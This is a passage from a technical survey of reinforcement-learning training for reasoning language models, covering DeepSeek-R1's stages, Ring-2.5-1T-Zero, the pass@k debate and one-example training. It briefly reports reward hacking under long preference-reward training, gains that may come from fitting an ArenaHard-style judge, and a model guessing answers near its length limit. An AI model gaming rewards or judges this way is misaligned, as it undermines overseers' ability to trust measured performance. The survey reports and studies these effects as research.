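| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 |
| Total | 804,745 | 5,355 |

The set contains about 4.3 billion tokens. Mathematics and code make up 92 per cent of the tokens, and general tasks only about 6 per cent, although more than a fifth of the examples are general. DeepSeek made Dev3 by fine-tuning V3-Base on the set for two or three passes.

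"Minimal supervised data" is therefore a fair description of the cold start but not of the finished model. If "thousands" means fewer than 10,000, the second set has at least 80 times as many examples as the first. But people wrote little of the reasoning in either set. Dev2 produced most of the second set, and a rule or another model checked its answers. DeepSeek kept handwritten reasoning to a minimum, with an exception. It says that where it had no reliable reward, it used human annotation to create supervised data and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps.

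DeepSeek estimates that generating the examples took 5,000 processor-hours and cost $10,000, or a little over one cent per example. Training R1 took another 41,000 hours and cost $82,000. These sums exclude the annotators' pay and the more expensive run that produced R1-Zero, whose traces DeepSeek needed for the cold start.

The same 800,000 examples were also useful for training smaller models. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on them, without reinforcement learning, and it scored 72.6 per cent on AIME 2024. A base model of the same size scored only 47.0 per cent after more than 10,000 steps of zero RL. For a small model, fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions therefore worked much better than reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek's argument against supervised fine-tuning does not apply to traces like these, which include doubts and checks.

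### Preference and safety rewards

The last stage took 1,700 steps. On reasoning problems, the model again earned rewards from rules. DeepSeek also added 66,000 general prompts, such as requests for creative writing or role-play, and 12,000 prompts that tested whether the model avoided harmful responses. No rule can score a poem, so two reward models judged these responses. (DeepSeek had trained them on the preference pairs and safety labels described earlier.)

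The helpfulness reward model scored only the final answer, so that it would interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The safety reward model scored both the reasoning and the answer, because harmful content can appear in either.

DeepSeek used the general prompts and the preference rewards only in the final 400 steps, because it found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. It also lowered the sampling temperature to 0.7, since higher values made the model's text incoherent at this stage.

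### What each stage added

DeepSeek tested every version on the same benchmarks. LiveCodeBench, which is new here, consists of programming problems. All scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, hard problems | 17.1 | 23.2 | 30.4 | 33.2 | 34.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
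| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The clearest success was on hard programming problems, where the score doubled and every stage contributed. All versions solved nearly all the easy problems, and accuracy on medium ones rose from 58.8 to 83.5 per cent.

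After the cold start, Dev1 was much better than R1-Zero at following instructions, as its IF-Eval score shows, but much worse at competition mathematics. Dev1 was made by fine-tuning V3-Base, not R1-Zero, on a few thousand examples, so its lower mathematics score doesn't show that fine-tuning damaged R1-Zero's reasoning. Dev1 scored 59.0 per cent on AIME, compared with 15.6 per cent for V3-Base. That is a large gain from so few examples, although a long reinforcement learning run had produced the traces.

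The same correction applies to IF-Eval. V3-Base scored 58.6 on it, so the cold start's gain was about 13 points over the base model, compared with 25 over R1-Zero. R1-Zero's lower score suggests that training on problems alone had weakened some of the base model's ability to follow instructions.

Reinforcement learning then restored much of the model's mathematical ability. Dev2 gained 15 points on AIME and 16 on CNMO, but its IF-Eval score barely changed. Dev3 brought the largest gain on Aider, which DeepSeek credits to the software engineering examples and the large amount of general data. Dev3 also beat Dev2 by 3 to 4 points on AIME and CNMO, although it had learned to reason largely by imitating Dev2. This may be because DeepSeek kept only Dev2's correct answers for training Dev3.

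The final stage had its greatest effect on open-ended requests, raising the AlpacaEval score by more than 25 points. The score on ArenaHard, another benchmark on which a language model compares replies, rose by about 17. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on judgements that DeepSeek-V3 made using ArenaHard's prompt format, so part of the ArenaHard gain may come from training the model to produce replies that this kind of judge rates highly.

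After all its training, R1 still scored lower than R1-Zero on CNMO and GPQA. Comparing Dev2 with R1-Zero is the best test of whether the cold start was the cause, since both had reinforcement learning on reasoning problems and only Dev2 had a cold start. Dev2 was worse on AIME, CNMO and GPQA, and better on programming. These results do not support the January 2025 claim of better performance in every area.

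However, R1-Zero and Dev2 differed in more than the cold start. All of R1's training took about 80 hours, against 198 for R1-Zero on the same number of processors. R1-Zero's token limit late in its run was twice Dev2's, and Dev2 was also trained with the language reward. Any of these differences could have limited Dev2's performance. DeepSeek concedes that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential "beyond the limitations of current human priors", but measuring how much the human style reduces performance would require two runs of equal length, one with a cold start and one without.

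R1's mathematical ability extends to new problems. It solved 75 per cent of the problems on AIME 2025, a contest held after its training, which is close to the 80 per cent that OpenAI's o1 solved.

### When a model cannot start without examples

Some models, unlike V3-Base, need a cold start. One example is the 5-billion-parameter video generator that Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained with GRPO in *Wan-R1*. Given a picture of a maze, it had to produce a video of a ball travelling along the shortest route. In the original model's videos, the ball never followed that route exactly in any of five kinds of maze.

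| Training, on regular mazes | Followed the best route exactly | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 6.9% |
| GRPO only | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| SFT only | 33.3% | 76.4% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 61.1% | 75.0% |

Reinforcement learning alone achieved nothing, even though the reward gave partial credit. Half of the reward depended on the share of steps that were correct before the first mistake, and a fifth on keeping the maze's walls unchanged. Some of the eight videos in a group probably scored higher than others, but the differences were too small, or too unrelated to finding the route, to teach the model the task. After fine-tuning on videos of solved mazes, the model succeeded often enough for GRPO to nearly double its score.

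A low success rate does not always make a cold start necessary. In *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, a small Qwen model could put a list of words in alphabetical order only 1.3 per cent of the time. After 500 steps of ordinary GRPO, it succeeded 53.3 per cent of the time.

The same paper tested a harder case, writing programs in Q, a terse language used in finance. The starting model solved none of the problems. It could produce valid Q code by chance, so ordinary GRPO taught it to do so 89.1 per cent of the time, but only 5.0 per cent of its programs passed every test.

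The researchers then put two solved examples in front of half the prompts and steadily reduced that share to zero by the end of training. Success rose to 26.3 per cent, with no examples in the test prompts. Here the method used 50 worked solutions, as temporary hints rather than text for the model to reproduce. It is not reliably better than plain reinforcement learning. With a different algorithm, the examples lowered accuracy on a matrix task from 8.7 to 1.7 per cent.

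Sometimes a model needs a cold start mainly to learn a procedure. *R3-RAG* (2025) trained models to alternate between reasoning and searching for documents, which base models could not yet do. A stronger model wrote example search sequences, and the researchers kept those that led to the right answer. Training on these examples taught the models the procedure, so more of their attempts succeeded once reinforcement learning began.

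### Cold starts in later models

Lambert reports that Alibaba's larger Qwen3 models followed much the same recipe as DeepSeek-R1. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), their reinforcement learning stage used only 3,995 problems, each with a verifier. Alibaba excluded problems used in the cold start and looked for the hardest ones that the cold-started model could still learn. Over 170 steps of reinforcement learning, the largest model's AIME 2024 score rose from 70.1 to 85.1 per cent.

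The model had already reached 70.1 per cent before this stage began, so most of its final score came from pretraining and the cold start. Alibaba also returned to supervised fine-tuning afterwards, to combine reasoning and direct answers in one model. The figure of about 4,000 problems therefore describes only one stage of training, as "thousands" does for DeepSeek-R1.

Other developers expanded the cold start. *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025) describes a cold start in which the Chinese company Meituan mid-trained the model on varied reasoning data, then gave it a compact round of SFT. The *Nanbeige4-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter model whose cold start used tens of millions of examples, about half of them in mathematics. Its developers tested sets of 0.5 million to 35 million examples and decided against a compact one. At that size, supervised training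 is a main source of the model's skill, and "cold start" means only that it came before reinforcement learning.

There is some evidence that this effort is worthwhile for small models. *Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start* (2025) compared several kinds of example traces for a 3-billion-parameter model that reads images as well as text. Traces from a 32-billion-parameter teacher worked best, giving an average score of 49.5 after SFT, which reinforcement learning raised only to 50.8. Across the kinds of traces, a higher score after the cold start strongly predicted a higher final score.

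By 2026, research teams routinely had larger models write their cold-start data:

- *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) took 40,000 examples from Doubao-Seed-1.6-thinking, a model by ByteDance. It also trained its verifier on that model's judgements, so any blind spot in Doubao could affect both the examples and the check.
- *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) used 2,000 examples from a large Qwen3 model. The researchers told this teacher to select one plausible but irrelevant piece of evidence on purpose and then discard it. The student thus learned to correct itself from mistakes that its teacher had staged.
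- *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) drew on 1,000 software and research tasks to prepare Qwen3-8B for work with tools, keeping only the attempts that passed a verifier. This raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 8.6 to 11.2 per cent. The newer Qwen3.5-9B went straight to reinforcement learning.

A model that skips the cold start in this way may still have seen examples. The researchers started with Alibaba's released version of Qwen3.5-9B, which already had whatever training Alibaba had given it. A model already trained on reasoning may also still need a cold start. *R3S* (2026) gave no cold start to two small Qwen3 models but gave one to a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's 800,000 examples. That model was poor at writing in the target languages, probably because DeepSeek's examples were mainly in Chinese and English.

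DeepSeek itself has kept the cold start and changed what follows. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the company trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and programming, each with an initial round of fine-tuning and then GRPO. It then combined more than ten of them into one model by on-policy distillation. In this method, the student writes its own answer, and training moves its probabilities for each next token towards those of the relevant specialist. The quantity to minimise is

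L = Σ wᵢ · D(student ‖ specialist i)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and wᵢ is the weight of specialist i. For R1, DeepSeek had the new model copy finished answers that passed a check. A V4 specialist instead guides the student at every token of the student's own attempt, including attempts that go wrong. This replaces the mixed reinforcement learning stage and supplies far more detailed supervision than a single reward per answer, but the supervision comes from other models.

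V4 also drops the conventional reward models that scored R1's general responses. Instead, the model itself uses written criteria to judge responses to tasks that are hard to verify, and DeepSeek trains this ability by reinforcement learning too. The company says this needs "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations" but does not give a number. People still supply some of the examples. DeepSeek (2026) states in its model card for V4 that its research team produces question-and-answer pairs "manually or automatically", and that a small portion may draw on what users have typed.

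## Ring-2.5-1T-Zero and the dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Few groups can afford zero RL on a model as large as DeepSeek's, so most later experiments have used much smaller ones. In July 2026, researchers at Renmin University of China and Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, reported an exception in *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026). They applied zero RL to Ling-2.5-1T-Base, a base model with a trillion parameters, 63 billion of them active for each token, and named the result Ring-2.5-1T-Zero. For comparison, they also trained a 104-billion-parameter model from the same family, with 7.4 billion active.

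Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve problems it could not solve before, or only makes it more reliable at problems it could already solve with enough attempts. Tang and colleagues used the run to address this dispute.

### Four stages of training

The first stage resembles the training of R1-Zero, with 16 answers to each problem and equal rewards for accuracy and format. Tang and colleagues doubled the limit on answer length every 800 steps, from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens.

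A base model seldom writes out its reasoning, so the tokens that begin a derivation or a check have low probabilities. GRPO's clipping slows the rise of these probabilities. With a 20 per cent limit, a token stops contributing to an update once its probability has risen from 1 to 1.2 per cent. Tang and colleagues used a variant called CISPO, which caps a token's weight, in this case at 5, but never drops the token from the update. They also summed the training signal over all the tokens in an answer without dividing by its length, so long correct answers counted for more. In tests on the 104-billion-parameter model, CISPO learned faster than GRPO but was less stable.

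Much of the instability came from a mismatch between the inference engine, which generates the answers quickly, and the separate training engine, which calculates the updates. Both use the same parameters, but they round numbers differently and so assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The ratio ρ of a token's current probability to its old one magnifies the difference, so an error of 0.1 in the logarithm of a probability changes the ratio by about 10.5 per cent. A method that boosts rare tokens also boosts these errors.

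According to Tang and colleagues, both probabilities in the ratio usually come from the inference engine, so the ratio does not account for the disagreement between the engines. When they trained the smaller model this way, the disagreement grew rapidly and the reward crashed within about 800 steps. IcePop, an existing method that limits extreme ratios, delayed the collapse until about step 2,700. They instead took the current probability from the training engine and the old one from the inference engine, so that the ratio compared the model being trained with the software that wrote the answer. Training then remained stable, but it also needed a KL penalty, without which it collapsed again. These comparisons all used the smaller model, so they are only indirect evidence of what the larger one required.

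The second stage, self-distillation, was meant to shorten the model's answers, which had kept getting longer even on problems it already solved at the first attempt. In a test on the smaller model, doubling the limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average length but barely raised the reward. Longer training on longer answers also widened the gap between the engines. Tang and colleagues therefore went back to the original base model, as DeepSeek had done for Dev3, and fine-tuned it on traces from the first-stage model. For each problem they selected the shortest correct trace, then had the model cut any passages it judged redundant.

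After this step, "zero RL" only partly describes the model's training. The first stage used no example traces, but the later stages began from a model trained on such traces, even if an earlier version of the same model had written them.

Tang and colleagues then resumed reinforcement learning without the KL penalty. They now divided each answer's training signal by its length, which kept answers from growing in their tests. Liu, Chen and colleagues had found nearly the opposite with a small Qwen model. Its wrong answers became much shorter without the division. The experiments used different models and algorithms, so the effect of dividing by length probably depends on the rest of the training setup.

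In the last stage, the researchers sorted problems into three levels of difficulty, with limits of 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 tokens. Each level had its own system prompt, an instruction placed before the problem. Users can choose one of these prompts to control how long the model reasons.

### Results

HMMT, like AIME, is a high-school mathematics competition, and IMOAnswerBench consists of olympiad-style problems with short answers. Scores are the average percentage of problems answered correctly in a single attempt.

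| Model | AIME 2026 | HMMT February 2026 | IMOAnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104-billion-parameter model, first stage | 65.3 | 50.3 | – |
| Ring-2.5-1T-Zero, first stage | 84.2 | 66.2 | 59.3 |
| After self-distillation | 88.1 | 71.2 | 63.8 |
| After the second reinforcement learning stage | 92.5 | 78.1 | 72.7 |
| Final model, long reasoning | 91.4 | 78.4 | 72.7 |
| Final model, medium reasoning | 90.8 | 74.1 | 70.8 |
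| Final model, short reasoning | 68.8 | 52.5 | 54.1 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 89.8 | 72.7 | 66.3 |
| Seven other frontier models | 94.6–98.3 | 82.6–96.7 | 81.0–91.4 |

Tang and colleagues describe the model as competitive with frontier models. That is fair for AIME, where its 92.5 per cent is less than one problem in 30 behind the lowest of the seven frontier models, but on IMOAnswerBench it trails the lowest of them by more than eight points. After the first stage alone, the model scored 89.1 per cent on AIME 2024, against 77.9 for R1-Zero, though it started from a newer and larger base model.

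Size made a large difference. The smaller model reached 71.7 per cent on AIME 2024 after 5,200 steps, well below the larger model's score after 3,600. Tang and colleagues' results do not consistently support their claim that the gap widens on harder benchmarks. The two models' first-stage scores differed by 21.5 points on HMMT February 2025 but by only 15.9 on HMMT February 2026, the benchmark on which both scored lowest.

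For the smaller model, imitation again worked better than reinforcement learning alone. Fine-tuning it on first-stage traces, apparently from the larger model, raised its AIME 2026 score to 78.0 per cent. Training the larger model to reason at three lengths slightly lowered its best AIME score, which Tang and colleagues attribute to interference between the three modes and a shortage of very long training examples. But medium-length reasoning came within a point of long reasoning on AIME while using an average of 8,085 tokens instead of 20,817.

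### Tests of the reasoning traces

Tang and colleagues also tested whether the traces were clear, useful for teaching other models, and concise. To assess clarity, they had a language model compare Ring's traces with those of four other models on 90 AIME problems. It chose Ring's in most of the comparisons with each model. The researchers shuffled the order of each pair to guard against position bias, but they do not name the judge or report a check against human readers. Ring's traces tend to have numbered steps and headings, and a judge could favour that layout even where the reasoning is no easier to follow.

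For the teaching test, the researchers fine-tuned other models on 100,000 of Ring's traces. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 78.4 per cent, compared with 72.6 for the version DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 examples. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 74.5, compared with 70.0 for DeepSeek's version. These are good results from a smaller dataset, but only about half of DeepSeek's examples concerned mathematics. Ring was also a stronger teacher than R1, and the two datasets probably covered different problems. The test therefore does not establish that Ring's style of reasoning caused the higher scores.

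On AIME problems that Ring and all four comparison models solved, Ring used an average of 6,368 tokens, less than half as many as any of the others. These were probably the easier problems, since every model solved them. Much of the brevity was also deliberate, because the researchers had trained Ring on its shortest correct traces.

The larger model developed several habits without a specific reward for them, including numbering its steps, checking its work and trying a second method. The smaller model had needed a hand-designed reward for structure and checking. Tang and colleagues see this as evidence that scale can replace such rewards. They suggest that the model's slang, such as "brain fart", came from internet forums in the pretraining text. The more useful habits may also have come from that text.

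Rewarding only the result can also encourage guessing. An unfinished answer earned nothing, so the model sometimes stopped reasoning and guessed near what seemed to be its length limit. Asked how many triangles appear in a 10 × 10 grid with one diagonal, it guessed 20. The correct number is 110. Each triangle is formed by the diagonal, one of 11 horizontal lines and one of 11 vertical lines. That gives 121 combinations, but in 11 of them the three lines meet at a single point and form no triangle.

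### "Without human-annotated data"

Tang and colleagues say that Ring learned to reason without any human-annotated data. This is accurate if they mean that nobody wrote worked solutions for the training they describe. But every accuracy reward depended on a reference answer, and they do not say where the problems and answers came from. They also chose how to sort the problems by difficulty and when to introduce harder ones.

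Later in training, many correct answers took forms that simple rules could not match, so the researchers had Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct, a model from Alibaba, compare each response with the reference answer. Any human examples or rankings Alibaba used to train Qwen to follow instructions therefore indirectly influenced Ring's rewards. Qwen could also make mistakes when comparing answers.

The base model's pretraining data is a larger unknown. The model's developer has not disclosed the datasets, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Ling* entry, so nobody outside the company can tell how many worked solutions the model was trained on before reinforcement learning began. Tang and colleagues write that pretrained knowledge forms a "rigid upper bound" on what zero RL can achieve.

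### What pass@k measures

To test whether such a bound exists, researchers need to know which problems a base model could already solve. A single attempt is a poor guide, because a model that fails once may succeed on the fiftieth try. They therefore use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

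Suppose one model has a 5 per cent chance of solving any problem on each attempt. The chance that 64 attempts all fail is 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4 per cent, so its pass@64 is about 96 per cent. Another model always solves 80 per cent of the problems and never solves the rest, so its pass@k is 80 per cent for any k. The second model is better for someone who needs one reliable answer, but the first has the higher pass@k when k is 32 or more.

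In practice, researchers do not know p. They sample n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k includes at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 2 of 256 answers are correct, pass@64 is about 44 per cent.

A large k also makes it more likely that a model will get a problem right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer about 64 per cent of the time. Coding problems are safer to use, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

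### The evidence for better selection

The dispute took its present form in April 2025, when Yue, Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University published *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts at each problem, but the starting models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts.

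Yue and colleagues also followed a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model through 450 steps of GRPO. They tested it on the 2,000 problems used in training and on 821 others from the same collection.

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Other problems, pass@1 | Other problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
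| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Single-attempt accuracy on the other problems nearly tripled, and most of that gain came in the first 150 steps. Meanwhile, the number of problems the model could solve within 256 attempts fell by about 43. On AIME 2024, a different trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once, and its base model solved the same 19 and four more.

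To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read the reasoning traces behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME, it had at least one for five of six problems, not counting one ambiguous case. These samples are small, but the same pattern appeared in programming, where guessing is much less of a concern.

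Their further claim, that every reasoning path of the trained model already exists in the base model, has weaker support. It rests partly on a test, using only two AIME problems, of the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's answers. The claim is also trivial in one sense, because a language model gives every possible text some probability, however small. The useful question is how many attempts the base model would need to find a solution.

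The curves do not cross in every comparison. *SimpleRL-Zoo* reports that after zero RL a model stayed 13 to 30 points ahead of its base model at every k up to 128, but Yue and colleagues found crossings within that range when they tested models from the same project. Verma also found that training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. Those figures would fit a test of 30 problems, and if so, the decline is a single problem.

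*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined models' internal representations instead of counting their answers. It found that RLVR changed which outputs the models tended to produce but not how they represented arithmetic errors. This agrees with Yue and colleagues' account, though for only one kind of reasoning.

### Longer runs and more attempts

One reply was that researchers had stopped training too soon and tested mainly on mathematics, which base models already handled well. NVIDIA therefore used ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model for thousands of steps on mathematics, code, science, instructions and logic puzzles. Its researchers argued that such training could reach solutions the original model did not. However, they started from a model that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on R1's traces, not from a base model.

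Several of ProRL's developers later joined outside researchers to test the released models question by question. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) sampled up to 8,192 answers per mathematics question and up to 16,384 per logic puzzle. They counted a question as solved if any answer passed the check. The second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the starting model had missed, but missed 175 that the starting model had solved. Both models solved another 2,388.

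Results on individual puzzles show that a model can become more reliable on a single attempt without solving more problems over many attempts. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL was right 96 per cent of the time on one attempt, against 12 per cent for the starting model, but both reached 100 per cent with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL scored 28 per cent on one attempt and the starting model 4 per cent, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30 per cent and the starting model 40 per cent. On three other kinds of puzzle, the first version of ProRL kept its lead at the largest number of attempts shown.

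Some of these gains and losses are due to chance. A model that solves a question once in 8,192 attempts on average will fail to solve it at all in about 37 per cent of samples of that size. But if training had changed nothing, chance should have produced about as many gains as losses, and the difference between 175 questions lost and 48 gained is too large for chance to explain. In models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, losses still exceeded gains, but by far fewer questions.

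Wu and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with SFT, using the same 7-billion-parameter base model and dataset. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, reinforcement learning solved 40.8 per cent with one attempt per problem, compared with 36.0 per cent for SFT. With 256 attempts, SFT solved 66.9 per cent and reinforcement learning 55.2 per cent. Across six benchmarks, SFT never reduced the number of problems solved at least once, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four. Yue and colleagues likewise found that a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 outperformed its base model at every number of attempts they tested. Worked solutions, whether written by people or models, can introduce methods that a model would be unlikely to find on its own.

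Sampling helps to explain the losses. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows that when training raises the probability of correct answers it has sampled, correct answers missing from the sample can become less likely. A valid solution with a 1 per cent chance of appearing on each attempt will be absent from about 85 per cent of groups of 16 attempts, but from only 0.6 per cent of groups of 512.

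Their experiment continued training a ProRL model whose progress had stalled after 3,000 steps. More training with 16 attempts per problem eventually lowered its mathematics scores, but with 512 attempts the scores rose again, so the plateau was partly due to sampling too few answers. The higher scores could come from solving new problems or from solving old ones more reliably, and the experiment does not show which.

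### Which comes first

Tang and colleagues propose that reinforcement learning first makes new solutions accessible (discovery) and then makes the model produce them consistently (sharpening). They found that during Ring's early training, pass@1024 rose and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing.

Part of the early rise could simply come from the base model learning to finish its answer and put it where the checker will find it. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found that accepting a correct answer in any marked box in the response raised the base model's scores on every benchmark, so the stricter check had rejected some correct answers because of where they appeared. Tang and colleagues also mean less by "discovery" than the word suggests, because they describe the abilities as dormant in the base model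 and deny that reinforcement learning can supply missing knowledge.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless found that, early in training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, though it later stopped solving a larger number of others. The base model may still have been able to solve the problems it failed, since a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 77 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

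The researchers call this overtraining. One success in eight attempts at a problem suggests a success rate of about 1 in 8, which puts pass@256 at almost 100 per cent. Further training on that problem can make the model solve it more reliably but can hardly raise pass@256, and it narrows the range of answers the model produces. When the researchers trained only on problems with no correct attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

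A model trained with ordinary GRPO learns nothing from such problems, so Chen and colleagues gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 without subtracting the group's average. Training then made the failed answers less likely and the alternatives more likely. A refined version of the method reached a pass@256 of 63.3 per cent on AIME 2025, against 53.3 for the base model and 46.7 for GRPO, but its pass@1 was slightly below GRPO's. The pass@256 gain over the base model amounts to three problems, and all the experiments used one model and one training set.

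Another group from Renmin University and Ant Group had earlier proposed the reverse order. Yao, Yu and colleagues argue in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) that training first exploits familiar choices and later explores rarer ones. Their analysis shows that the expected change to a token's score is proportional to the token's current probability, so the score of a promising but rare token barely changes at first. Once the familiar choices are close to certain, their scores grow more slowly, and a better alternative can become more likely when it happens to be sampled.

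The mechanism is plausible, and Yao and colleagues demonstrate it in a toy example with a few possible actions. But in actual runs, the number of solvable problems has tended to peak early. Wu and colleagues saw coverage of AIME 2025 and Minerva rise at intermediate checkpoints, then finish below its starting level. Chen and colleagues saw a similar pattern with individual problems. Ring's pass@1024 levelled off without a reported decline, so a later loss may not be inevitable. Ring's size, its training recipe or the period Tang and colleagues measured could explain the difference.

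### Where new ability does appear

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that ordinary RLVR, without an outside source of exploration, can only exploit, preserve or lose what the base model already contains. The clearest gains in the range of problems a model can solve have come from training that gives it more than a single right-or-wrong mark.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used programming puzzles that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed on every sampled attempt, so rewarding only full solutions would have taught it nothing. The researchers first gave partial credit for each test a program passed, then rewarded only complete solutions. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1 per cent of attempts succeeded fully. By the end, pass@k had risen by nearly 100 percentage points. This gain is hard to describe as better selection among solutions the model could already find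 in practice. The method required tests that could measure partial progress, and partial credit alone soon stopped helping.

Changing the model's input can also help. In *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning failed to increase pass@k on two difficult puzzles, Sokoban and Futoshiki. When the model received the current state of the puzzle instead of a growing list of past moves, pass@k rose well above the starting model's.

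Yue and colleagues had suggested that repeated interaction with an environment might overcome the limit they observed. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) supports this suggestion. It found that models trained to act over several turns, on tasks that included a grid game and programming, stayed ahead of their starting versions as the number of attempts grew. The result held for three reinforcement learning algorithms and several models. In multi-turn tasks, the environment responds to each action, so the model can learn from information that was not in its original prompt.

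The effect of reinforcement learning may also depend on whether the model has already been trained on worked solutions. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints saved partway through pretraining. When SFT on solutions to the same questions came first, reinforcement learning only sharpened the model. Without that SFT, it raised both pass@1 and pass@32. The researchers suggest that SFT had already shown the model the available solutions, so there was little left to discover through reinforcement learning. Thirty-two attempts is a modest number, though, and some base models in Yue and colleagues' experiments needed more than that to overtake their trained versions.

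## Training with one problem, no answers or wrong answers

If reinforcement learning mainly strengthens abilities a model already has, it may need much less supervision than DeepSeek gave R1-Zero. In 2025, researchers began testing this by training models on a single problem, on problems without answers, on problems that models had invented, and with rewards unrelated to correctness. Several of these runs raised scores almost as much as ordinary RLVR did. However, the largest gains came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, and later tests suggest that these models had already seen some of the benchmark questions.

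### One problem

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small base model specialised in mathematics, on one problem at a time. Each batch contained 128 copies of the problem, and the model answered each copy eight times, making 1,024 attempts per step. Training on one geometry problem raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 36.0 to 73.6 per cent and the average over six mathematics benchmarks from 17.6 to 35.7 per cent. Training on 1,209 problems gave almost the same results, 73.6 and 35.9 per cent.

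In another problem, which the researchers studied in detail, the task is to calculate how fast the wind must blow to exert a certain pressure on a sail. The untrained model could already do nearly all of it, and its answers varied mainly at the last step, taking the cube root of 2,048. The root is about 12.7, which the model gave in 57.8 per cent of samples. The model gave 12.8, the answer in the answer key, in 6.3 per cent. Training therefore rewarded the less accurate answer, but MATH-500 accuracy still reached 74 per cent.

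Within 100 steps the model gave the expected answer nearly every time, but its benchmark scores kept rising for more than 1,000 more steps. This is odd, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that all earn the same reward. An entropy term in the training objective partly explains the continued improvement. It keeps the model's attempts varied by encouraging it to spread its probability over more tokens. Without that term, scores improved little after about step 150. By step 1,860 the model's reasoning on the sail problem had become a mix of the correct calculation and fragments of several languages, though its answers to test questions were still readable.

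Wang and colleagues tested how much the answer key mattered by changing which answer to the sail problem earned the reward. The scores below are each run's best on each benchmark.

| Answer that earned the reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 36.0 | 6.7 |
| 12.8, the original key | 74.8 | 17.5 |
| 12.7, the more accurate answer | 73.4 | 17.9 |
| 4, a wrong answer the model sometimes gave | 57.0 | 9.2 |
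| A large number the model never gave | 64.4 | 9.6 |
| None; entropy term only | 63.4 | 8.8 |

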